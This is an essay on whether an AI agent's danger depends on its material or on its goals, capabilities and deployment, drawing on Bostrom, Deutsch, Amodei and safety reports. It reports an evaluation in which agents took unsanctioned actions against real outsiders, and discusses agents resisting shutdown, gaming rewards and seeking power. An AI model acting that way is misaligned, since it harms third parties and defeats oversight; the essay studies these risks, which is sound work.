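# Whether the danger from an intelligence depends on what it is made of

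## What the question asks

Human intelligence runs in living brains, and artificial intelligence runs on silicon chips. Whether this difference in material makes an intelligent agent more or less dangerous is an open question. Two older debates are relevant to it. The first is about whether machines might escape human control, a worry about as old as computing that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised. The second is about whether a mind needs a brain like ours, which philosophers have disputed since the 1960s.

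Suppose a company hires a systems administrator and gives her a login that lets her read customer records, run code on the servers, approve payments up to a limit and open accounts with a cloud provider. The company then gives the same login, with the same limits, to an AI agent (a language model that can carry out tasks using software tools). Either could leak the records, pay a false invoice or wipe the servers.

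Much of the danger here comes from the access that the login gives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, lists three features of an AI system's surroundings that can affect how much harm it could do: how critical the systems it touches are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. The list is for AI systems, but it applies equally well to a new employee, and in this example the administrator and the agent match on all three. So the comparison has to be between the workers themselves. The administrator sleeps, types with one pair of hands and can go to prison. The company can start a second agent, or a thousand, the same day, each with everything the first learned in training. These differences look large, but it is much less clear which of them come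 from the silicon, which from the agent's being software, and which from how its makers trained it.

### The terms

The substrate of a mind is the physical material it runs on, which is neurons for the administrator and chips for the machine. Both workers are agents, because an agent is any person or system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Goals here are the outcomes an agent's behaviour tends to bring about across situations. Saying that an agent has a goal in this sense predicts where its behaviour will lead if circumstances change, and does not imply that the agent feels anything.

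An agent's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, and they include its speed and numbers as well as its cleverness. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, supports this broad definition by distinguishing intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, from the wider notion of optimization power, which also depends on an agent's allies and resources. For example, a mediocre embezzler with many accomplices may well steal more than a brilliant one working alone.

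An agent can be very capable but harmless, or malicious but inept, so its goals and capabilities need to be assessed separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes what an AI system could do to undermine human control from how often, and why, it does so. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends a well-known argument for existential risk from AI, one premise of which is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The third factor is deployment, meaning the access, tools, instructions and safeguards with which someone puts an agent to work.

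A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on digital computers. The neural networks behind current AI agents store what they have learned as a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the list can copy it as a file. A copy is one running instance of such a model. If the company starts a thousand copies of one model, they all have the same weights, but each has its own task and context. The administrator's knowledge is in her brain and can't be copied as a file, so her successor will have to learn it again.

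The threat is possible serious harm to people, up to takeover or extinction. Takeover means that an AI system, a person or a small group seizes lasting control over a society. The definition includes people because one that only machines could meet would settle the comparison in advance. The usual phrase in AI policy, "loss of control", covers only AI. The *Singapore Consensus* defines it as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, so a general's coup would not count, however much damage it did.

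Experts disagree about how likely the far end of the scale, human extinction, is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find it plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, observes that writers on existential risk rarely specify who counts as "us". If some AI systems did, a future in which only they survived might not be our extinction. In comparing the administrator with the agent, "people" should therefore mean human beings, because counting AI systems as people could make the danger appear smaller.

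Whether the agent is conscious is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues define deception, persuasion and the other capabilities that worry them only by a system's observable outputs and their effects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that a completely unconscious system could still pose risks if it can tell when people are watching and adapt its behaviour accordingly.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues against leaving consciousness out of the question, on the grounds that provably non-conscious AI would reduce existential risk. An AI that believes itself conscious, or a company that believes this of its AI, might conclude that morality favours AI in every conflict, even if that means killing all humans. That may be a good reason to care what AI systems believe about themselves. But the danger comes from the belief and the conduct that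 follows from it, and an unconscious system that falsely believed itself conscious would act the same way.

### Substrate independence

Substrate independence is the thesis that different materials could carry out the same thinking. One argument for it comes from computer science. A machine is Turing-complete, or universal, if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A laptop with unlimited memory would be universal, and so would a person with a pencil, a rulebook and unlimited paper, though the person would work very slowly.

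In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked the physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch argues that brains are universal, so their hardware limits thought only through speed and memory. He then considers the objection that some mental abilities, such as love, might need special tissue. He replies that such tissue would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and changing concentrations of chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could therefore do the same job, and nobody could tell the difference. This conclusion assumes that a computer can work out what the tissue would have done, which someone who thinks brains do something no computer can calculate would reject.

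Philosophers have a similar idea called multiple realizability, which Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, defines as one cognitive kind or process having, actually or possibly, more than one relevantly different physical realizer. Hilary Putnam made the classic argument for it, first published in 1967. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) argued against the theory that pain is a certain physical-chemical state of the brain. If that were so, he reasoned, mammals, reptiles and octopuses in pain would all have to share that state, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in it. The theory also had to hold for every psychological state, so it would be false if a mammal and an octopus shared even one, perhaps hunger, with a different physical basis in each.

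Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which he explained using ideas from computing. A creature can be described by a table that gives, for every combination of internal state and sensory inputs, the probability of each next state and each movement. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so anything that fills the same role in the table counts as the same state. A thermostat is a simple example. It has two states, "heating" and "waiting", and a rule for switching between them when the room gets cold or warm. A metal strip, a chip, or a caretaker with a notebook can follow that rule.

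Putnam offered all this as an empirical hypothesis and conceded that it might be wrong. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same physical structure although they evolved from different kinds of cells, so evolution might conceivably have produced the same physical basis for pain everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, John Bickle, a later critic, pointed to evidence that flies, sea slugs and vertebrates may all use one molecular switch in forming long-term memories. Ken Aizawa replied that the proteins involved differ between species. Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger argued that two things do the same job in really different ways much less often than philosophers had assumed.

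We can assess the danger without settling most of this dispute, which is about whether a machine could be in the same mental state as a person. The company with the two workers only needs to know whether software can plan, write code, mislead an auditor and move money. If it can, the servers are at risk whether or not a machine could feel pain.

### What the thesis leaves open

Substrate independence, if true, means only that the same function could run in another material. It doesn't guarantee that the function would run as fast or as cheaply there, or that anyone could copy it.

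The definition of universality includes the condition "given enough time and memory", and the amounts can be enormous. Sotala collects estimates, published between 1997 and 2008, of the computing power a digital mind would need. For a brain emulation, a hypothetical digital mind that reproduces the working structure of a particular brain, the likeliest range was $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations a second to keep pace with the original. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human thinking tasks by whatever method works, some guesses were as low as $10^{11}$. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second would run an emulation at human speed if the lowest estimate is right, but would need nearly four months for each second of thought if the highest is. The emulation would satisfy the thesis in either case, but could do much harm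 quickly only at the faster speed.

Deutsch expects people to close such gaps. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argues, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel objected that the brain's speed and memory can't be expanded so easily. His objection has some force, because proving that an upgrade is possible in principle doesn't show who will get it first.

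Changing the physical arrangement can also preserve a function but make it worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual nerve fibres in ferret embryos to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals had some vision, but significantly less than ferrets with ordinary wiring. Whether a mind can be copied is a separate question. Sotala notes that copying a digital mind requires only access to the hardware to run it. This is true because a digital mind exists as a file. A machine might compute everything a brain computes but store what it had learned in a form that nobody could read out, and then it could not be copied this way.

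### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of dangerous AI often conflate claims that need different evidence. The boldest is that silicon itself is dangerous. To support it, someone would have to find a harm that comes from the chip rather than from the agent's goals, abilities or access.

A more modest claim is that being digital gives a mind dangerous properties. Software can move to faster hardware as it appears, and it can multiply as fast as its owner can find machines. The evidence for this claim comes from engineering and prices, and the answer may differ between digital minds. A mind that needed a whole data centre to run one slow instance would be neither fast nor numerous. The claim also doesn't cover goals, since copying extends the reach of a conscientious agent as much as that of a crooked one. Brain emulations and computers built from living neurons help test how much of the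 danger comes from the digital form and how much from the material.

The remaining claim is that present AI systems have dangerous goals because of how people make them. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights on examples until its behaviour scores well, and they cannot fully predict what it will do in other situations. A model is misaligned if its goals conflict with those its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure came from the training examples, and different examples might have prevented it on the same chips.

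Evidence that such failures could grow into a loss of control is still thin. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The *Singapore Consensus* repeated this judgement in August but relied on the February report, so the two count as one opinion, which is ageing because the field moves fast. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available tests and rated the plausibility weak, but it attributed the rating to immature tests and warned against reading it as a finding of low risk.

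Suppose the company's agent wipes the servers. If it did so because training had rewarded it for freeing disk space, the fault lies in its goals. If a thousand copies did so in the same minute, before anyone could stop them, their digital form made the damage worse. An investigator could establish both facts without knowing what the processors were made of.

There are three main views on how the administrator and the agent compare. On the first, only goals, capabilities and deployment matter. On the second, artificial minds would be no more dangerous than people, and perhaps less so. On the third, digital minds are a distinct danger because they can be fast, numerous and exactly alike.

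## The view that goals, capabilities and deployment decide the danger

If only goals, capabilities and deployment matter, then someone who knew all three for a given agent would learn nothing more about the danger by finding out what the agent was made of. A formula makes this exact. Let $H$ stand for serious harm within some period, say a year, and let $G$, $C$, $D$ and $S$ stand for the agent's goals, capabilities, deployment and substrate. The claim is that

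$$P(H \mid G, C, D, S) = P(H \mid G, C, D).$$

The bar means "given". The left side is the probability of harm given all four facts about the agent, and the right side is the probability when we leave out the substrate. Statisticians call this relation conditional independence.

Once we know a car's speed, brakes and driver, knowing its colour doesn't help us predict whether it will crash. Red cars might still crash more often than grey ones, if fast drivers happen to like red. Similarly, the formula allows digital minds to be more dangerous than people on average. It rules out only a difference in danger between agents with the same goals, capabilities and deployment.

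### The two workers again

Suppose first that the company's administrator and AI agent are as alike as possible. The agent runs as a single copy at human speed, with the administrator's skill and the same goal of clearing the queue of support requests. Both use the same login under the same rules. On this view, the agent is exactly as likely as the administrator to wipe the servers this year.

A change in goals alone can raise the risk from either the administrator or the agent. The administrator might want revenge after learning that the company has passed her over for promotion. If the agent's developers happened to reward it for closing requests, whether or not it solved the problem, it might delete the account that a complaint is about.

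Running a thousand copies of the agent with its original goals changes only its capabilities. If each copy can approve payments of up to \$5,000, one shared mistake about an invoice could cost \$5 million in a morning. A thousand human administrators who had all learned the same wrong rule and worked equally fast would lose the same amount.

The next case returns to one copy and changes only the deployment. The company now requires a second person to approve every payment and deletion, which protects it against both the agent and the administrator.

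Suppose engineers rebuilt the agent on other hardware, or even in living cells, so that it did the same things at the same speed with the same login. If the formula is right, the change of material would not affect the company's risk.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks people worry too much about catastrophes from AGI, holds a version of this view. Project Syndicate quotes him arguing that such worries treat AI too much like a person, and that we should instead ask who controls the technology, what they want and what regulations they face. These questions cover deployment and the goals of the people in charge but leave out the machine's goals, which matter if a machine can pursue something that nobody in charge wants. Two arguments from the philosophy of AI concern that possibility.

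### Clever agents with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit in principle on its final goals, meaning the goals that it pursues for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. He called this the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom's argument depends on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan needs a goal, but the same search will work for a different goal. A navigation app that finds the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route away from a bank robbery. Bostrom's own examples include an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates the digits of pi forever. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory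 for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The main objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless and that killing people is wrong. If there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, then enough intelligence should make an agent good.

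Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man always prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. His preference may well be irrational, but he could be brilliant at arranging his life around it. Bostrom's reply seems good enough for assessing danger, because an agent's ability to do harm depends on its planning skill, whatever else we think wisdom includes.

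A more serious limit is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised mathematical agents and as physical ones. But a possible agent may be very unlikely, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might not be easy in practice. So the company can infer from orthogonality that its agent's high test scores don't guarantee good goals, but not that the agent's goals are bad.

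Bostrom also gives a reason to expect goals to vary with the kind of mind. Human brains are nearly identical, and evolution shaped them all, so even very different people tend to care about food, injury, their children and what others think of them. An AI need not care about any of these. This is consistent with the view that goals, capabilities and deployment decide the danger, because the difference in danger comes from the difference in goals. But we often can't observe an agent's goals directly, and then knowing that it is an AI rather than a person may be useful evidence about them.

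### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to do the same things, because some means are useful for almost any end. He calls this instrumental convergence and credits the underlying idea to two papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008.

An agent whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would leave it with fewer digits. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it calculate faster, and better technology and reasoning would help it use them. None of this requires the agent to be greedy or afraid of death. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that most people have good reason to fill in their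 tax returns but no drive to do so.

A small goal doesn't necessarily make an agent safe. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, as long as the checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

The argument applies to people too. Money, allies and staying in office will help an ambitious politician with almost any programme. For both people and machines, the argument's limits depend on the agent's capabilities and situation. An agent has little reason to gather resources if getting them would set back its goals more than having them would help, and Bostrom concedes that equally powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways we do not yet fully understand. If a very powerful agent had no rivals, it would matter little to everyone else whether its final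 goal concerned sand or pi, but it would matter a great deal whether the agent also cared about people or about obeying an order to stop.

The main objection to instrumental convergence is that an AI can have a reason to seek power without seeking it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, criticises people who treat the argument as proof that advanced AI will inevitably seek power. They reason that developers train a model on many different tasks, that gaining power helps with most of them, and that the model will therefore learn to seek power whatever the task. Amodei replies that this assumes a model with a single narrow goal, pursued by whatever means work best. In his company's research, models look far messier. They pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from the human writing they train on, and later training mostly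 selects among these characters. A model that has learned to behave like a conscientious assistant may never conclude that a task calls for seizing power.

Amodei has a commercial interest in the idea that careful training can work, and much of his evidence comes from his own company. But the logical point doesn't depend on that evidence. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, observes that his answers to critics of orthogonality rely on the possibility of an AI with stable final goals that override everything else. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems have such goals.

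Amodei still expects some of the strange behaviours that come out of training to be persistent and destructive, and thinks they could become dangerous to humanity as models grow more capable. For instance, a model might take an idea about animal rights to the extreme and decide that humans deserve to die. The model's particular goals would then matter a great deal, and it might have got them in a way that had nothing to do with seeking power.

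### A country of geniuses

Amodei's essay also contains a thought experiment that closely fits the view that only goals, capabilities and deployment matter. He imagines that a new country appears in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and who think ten times as fast as anyone else. He then asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about.

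Amodei lists five risks. The country might be hostile and able to dominate the world. It might be obedient, like a nation of mercenaries, and help terrorists cause destruction. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, and the rapid changes it caused might destabilise societies in ways that are hard to foresee. He thinks a competent official would call the country perhaps the most serious threat to national security in a century or more.

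The story is based on how governments already assess one another. Amodei notes that people worried about world domination by Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and he reasons that a much more capable country could attempt it too. The adviser has to ask what the country wants, how strong it is and who controls it, which are questions about goals, capabilities and deployment. She could answer them all without finding out whether the inhabitants had brains.

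But Amodei says the analogy is imperfect. The geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. They would also have no bodies, which he considers the best argument that they could not take over. He answers that they could use existing robots and self-driving cars or design new machines, and that people already get a great deal done through others they have never met. The usual remedy for an aggressive state is for other states to balance its power, but AI systems meant to keep one another in check might all fail together, because AI companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few base models.

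It also takes decades to raise and educate 50 million people, whereas Amodei's country could appear almost overnight because the computers that trained one model could then run millions of copies of it. His story takes the country's capabilities as given, so it supports the claim that a given set of capabilities is equally alarming in any material. It can't show that the material had nothing to do with how the country got them.

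### The same model in different deployments

Anthropic recently came close to changing an agent's deployment while keeping the agent the same. On 1 September 2026 it released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for the general public, and its safeguards block biology and cybersecurity tasks that could help an attacker. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

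According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, users can ask Fable 5.1 to find a weakness in a program's source code, but if they then ask for a way to exploit it, the request goes to an older and weaker model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on. Much of this gap is probably due to weaker models taking over the tasks that triggered the safeguards, though some of it could be chance.

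So users can get different results from two deployments of the same weights. But the test measured useful work, and the gap in potential harm could be larger or smaller. It also isn't clear which version is safer as deployed, since Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards but more carefully chosen users.

Evidence about behaviour comes from tests of advanced models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In July 2026 its staff ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times in total, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they wanted to see the most that the models could do, so they gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber work. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm,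 and a human reviewer blocked the most serious attempt.

Several other features of the set-up may have contributed. The challenge was hard, and mistakes in some of the instructions led agents to believe they could not solve it without going beyond their task. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. These conditions don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs they took unsanctioned actions even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge in the intended way.

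The model also mattered. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. We should be careful with these rates because the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

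AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It reports no matching runs with the internet closed or the filters on, so the counts don't show how much each choice contributed. It also didn't compare the agents with human testers who had the same freedom and the same impossible instructions, so the incident doesn't show whether a person with the same goals and abilities would have acted differently. It is still good evidence that a permissive deployment can let a model act against outsiders.

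### Human motives and machine skill

An AI system can also be dangerous when it does exactly what its user asks. The user then supplies the goal and the system much of the skill, so there is little point in asking which of the two is the dangerous one.

Amodei argues that until now a link between skill and restraint has protected us. Killing large numbers of people takes both motive and ability, and the two seldom go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. There have been rare exceptions. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve gas, and a biodefence researcher seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Amodei fears that AI will break this link by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of an expert virologist.

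How much this matters depends on how much AI increases the ability of people who already have the motive. As an invented example, suppose that in a country of 100 million people, one person in a million wants to cause mass death, and one in 10,000 of those has the skill. Then 100 people have the motive, and the expected number who also have the skill is 0.01. If AI tripled the share with the skill, that number would rise to 0.03. If AI gave the skill to one in ten of the 100, it would rise to 10. Only the larger change would break the link between skill and restraint.

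According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this effect in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

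The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though even there the evidence for a real difference was weak. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

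This is evidence against the idea that the AI of mid-2025 turned novices into virologists, but weaker evidence against a modest effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. Their pooled range includes a doubling but not a tripling. They also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, but the volunteers had only four hours of training in using AI, and later models may give better help. Since the volunteers were paid students, the trial also could not test the patience or determination of a would-be killer.

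Anthropic's judgement of its newer models is less reassuring. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, though it admits that it is hard to be fully confident about this. It based this judgement on expert reviews and computer-based tests, not on a laboratory trial with novices. The reviewers found that users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Hong and colleagues likewise suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer. A model's score on expert questions may therefore overstate how much it helps a beginner, but the latest models could still help beginners much more than those of mid-2025 did.

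Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument concerns motive. Most lone attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and they may lack the patience for a project that takes months, or prefer a weapon that won't infect them too. He thinks this is flimsy protection, because the motive has to arise only once, and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown great patience. Still, even a large increase in skill would not translate directly into attacks, because a person would have to choose this form of violence and keep at it.

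### Does the view say anything?

Someone might object that the view is empty because an agent's capabilities depend partly on its material. Silicon lets an agent run fast and in many copies, so the material contributes to the danger, even if only through those capabilities.

The objection runs together two effects. The direct effect of the material is whatever difference it makes between agents whose goals, capabilities and deployment are the same. Its total effect also includes the ways in which it changes those three factors. The formula at the start says only that the direct effect is zero. If that is so, the total risk from agents made of a given material is

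$$P(H \mid S) = \sum_{g,c,d} P(H \mid g,c,d)\,P(g,c,d \mid S).$$

On this view, the average risk from agents made of a given material is the sum of the risks of each combination of goals, capabilities and deployment, weighted by how common that combination is among those agents. The material can change how common a combination is, but not how risky it is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all administrators have the same goals and permissions, but one slow enough for a supervisor to stop has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and one too fast to stop has a 5% chance. If all human administrators are slow, the risk from each is 1%. If 80% of AI agents are fast, the average risk from an agent is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%. Choosing an AI agent over a human therefore adds 3.2 percentage points of risk on average, even though a slow agent is no more dangerous than a slow person.

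The material can also affect the danger by shaping an intelligence's goals. Bostrom notes that software that can copy itself exactly need not put much value on the survival of any one body, because another copy can pursue the same goal. The material can also affect deployment, in ways that raise or lower the danger. A company may give an agent wider access because the agent is cheap, or it may record everything the agent does in a way that no human employee would accept. Silicon could therefore lower the overall risk if the safeguards it makes possible outweigh the added speed and numbers.

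Part of the objection still holds. If defenders of the view could invent a new "capability" each time a silicon agent turned out to be more dangerous than a matching person, no evidence would count against the view. They need to say in advance which goals, capabilities and features of deployment they will compare, and to describe these without mentioning the material. A persistent difference in harm between matched agents would then be evidence against the view.

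One slow agent can be matched with one human administrator who has the same narrow job, but a thousand fast copies cannot be matched with any group of people, because no group works as fast or shares what it learns as exactly. So for large numbers of digital minds, the claim that what they are made of has no direct effect on the danger rests on argument rather than comparison.

The company could still use the distinction. It needs to know the total effect, including everything that tends to come with silicon, when deciding whom to hire, but to make the agent safer it needs to know where the risk comes from. If the risk comes from the agent's speed, the company can limit how many payments the agent makes in an hour. Moving the same agent to a different kind of chip would not reduce that risk.

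## The views that artificial minds would be no more dangerous than people, or less

Even if danger depends on goals, capabilities and deployment, artificial minds could still differ from people in how dangerous they are on average. Several well-known thinkers expect them to be no worse. David Deutsch argues that a true AGI would be a person, with a person's potential for good and evil. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a machine has no reason to crave power, because that craving came from evolution. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer can't want anything. They can't all be right, since Deutsch's AGI would want its freedom, Pinker's might be happy to serve us forever, and Searle's would want nothing.

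### Deutsch's argument that an AGI would be a person

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. He imagines an early human watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy a task this complicated, the watcher has to guess what each step is for and correct the guess, since most first guesses are wrong. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch believes that all new knowledge comes from this kind of guessing and criticism. If so, an AGI would have to think in fundamentally the same way as humans do, and Deutsch calls both "people".

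Deutsch argues that brains are universal computers, so a person can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory. On this view, no AGI could have thoughts as far beyond ours as ours are beyond an insect's. He also expects technology to remove any gap in speed or memory. An AGI that turned against civilisation would then be much like a person who did so. AGIs could be very dangerous, he writes, "exactly as humans are". He seems to have kept this view. The host of a February 2026 podcast interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, sums it up as the belief that AGIs "will pose no greater risk than humans".

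The danger from an agent depends on what it can do now, whereas universality concerns what a mind could eventually think. Patel raised a human version of this gap with Deutsch, citing a literacy survey in which 21% to 24% of Americans could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, their hardware was not what held them back. He said they would have to learn what amounts to another culture, including its logic and mathematics, and they might not want to. That may be right, but two universal minds can still differ enormously in what they can do as long as one of them hasn't done the learning. For example, a receptionist who could have learned to hack, but hasn't, can't defend a company against a brilliant hacker.

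Häggström has a similar complaint about Deutsch's earlier book, *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in which Deutsch concluded that humans and AIs would be equal "in every important sense". In a reply that a reader quotes in the comments on his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), Häggström argues that people have plenty of shortcomings here and now, so Deutsch's theory doesn't rule out robots that could exterminate us, and that their military superiority would surely be an important inequality. In the same comments he adds that if universality protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

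The reader rightly protested that Deutsch never claimed any such protection. Deutsch wrote in the same passage that automation would let human thinking run faster and with more memory, so he knew that speed and memory matter, but they may matter more than he allows. A critic of AI safety research who relies on Deutsch's book, and whom the reader also quotes, estimates that an AGI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a brain would be very roughly as good as 1,000 people working on the same problem. A thief with 1,000 helpers is much more dangerous than a thief alone, even if the helpers have no ideas he couldn't have had himself.

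### Whether people could keep up

Parity therefore depends on people getting the faster hardware too. Deutsch is confident that they will, and points out that people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. In an interview with Joel Hellermark and Gustav Söderström for the podcast *Strange Loop* (2025), he estimated that language models had perhaps doubled how fast he works when writing. He argued that a fast AGI is just an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too.

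But a faster computer doesn't make a person think faster. If the company's administrator has to read each security alert and decide how to respond, a faster laptop saves her only the time she spends waiting for it. To keep up with an AGI, she would need something that made her read and decide faster. Deutsch does expect such technology, and predicted add-ons for the brain in *The Beginning of Infinity*.

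It matters a great deal how soon people get add-ons that let them think as fast as an AGI. If an AGI thinks $k$ times as fast as people, and people take $T$ years to catch up, the AGI will by then have had $(k-1)T$ more years of thinking than any one of them. An AGI ten times as fast with a two-year lead would get 18 extra years. It would also keep whatever it had gained in that time, and if that included control of the army and the power stations, it could decide whether anyone got the add-ons at all.

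Deutsch has a better answer about how much the extra thinking would achieve. He told Hellermark and Söderström that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking, but an astronomer who needs three years of satellite data will still have to wait three years. He also doubts that an AI could improve its own hardware in a sudden runaway burst, because better hardware takes experiments. This limits some dangers more than others, since inventing a new weapon may require waiting for laboratory results, while emptying bank accounts over a network does not.

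### Citizens, slaves and products

Deutsch thinks AGIs would be no more dangerous than people, provided they grow up as free members of an open society. He compares making an AGI to raising a child, and the fear of rogue AGIs to the old worry that rebellious young people will reject their culture's moral values. He would give AGIs full human rights. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, an episode of Joseph Walker's podcast, he guessed that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and thought we could do better with AGIs if we took the problem seriously.

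If AGIs went wrong at that rate, a billion of them would include about ten serious dangers, which a civilisation might cope with. But Deutsch's guess comes from our experience with human children, who have human brains and usually human parents, and nobody has such experience with AGIs.

Deutsch regards an AGI that is forced to work for people as a slave, and he told Pinker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to end in catastrophe. He guesses that we won't enslave AGIs, but a company that builds one to sell its labour has an obvious reason not to free it. So someone could accept everything Deutsch says about minds and still expect the first AGIs to be more dangerous than most people.

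Häggström objects to the comparison with slavery. He argues that if giving an AGI our values made it a slave, then bringing up children to share our values would enslave them too. He and Deutsch may be closer than they sound, because Deutsch also wants AGIs to absorb the culture of an open society, and expects us to change our laws on education to make sure they don't become enemies of that society. They differ over whether the makers should fix an AGI's values in advance. Deutsch thinks an AGI must be free to criticise and replace whatever it starts with.

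Deutsch's answer about copying also depends on the condition. When Hellermark suggested running a billion minds as good as Deutsch's, Deutsch replied that an AGI would rarely want to clone itself. It would own the computer it ran on, the clone would need another, and the two would compete for the same jobs. He said people are valuable because they are different. This is a reasonable guess about an AGI with property and a career. An AGI that belonged to a company would have neither, and the company could copy it without asking.

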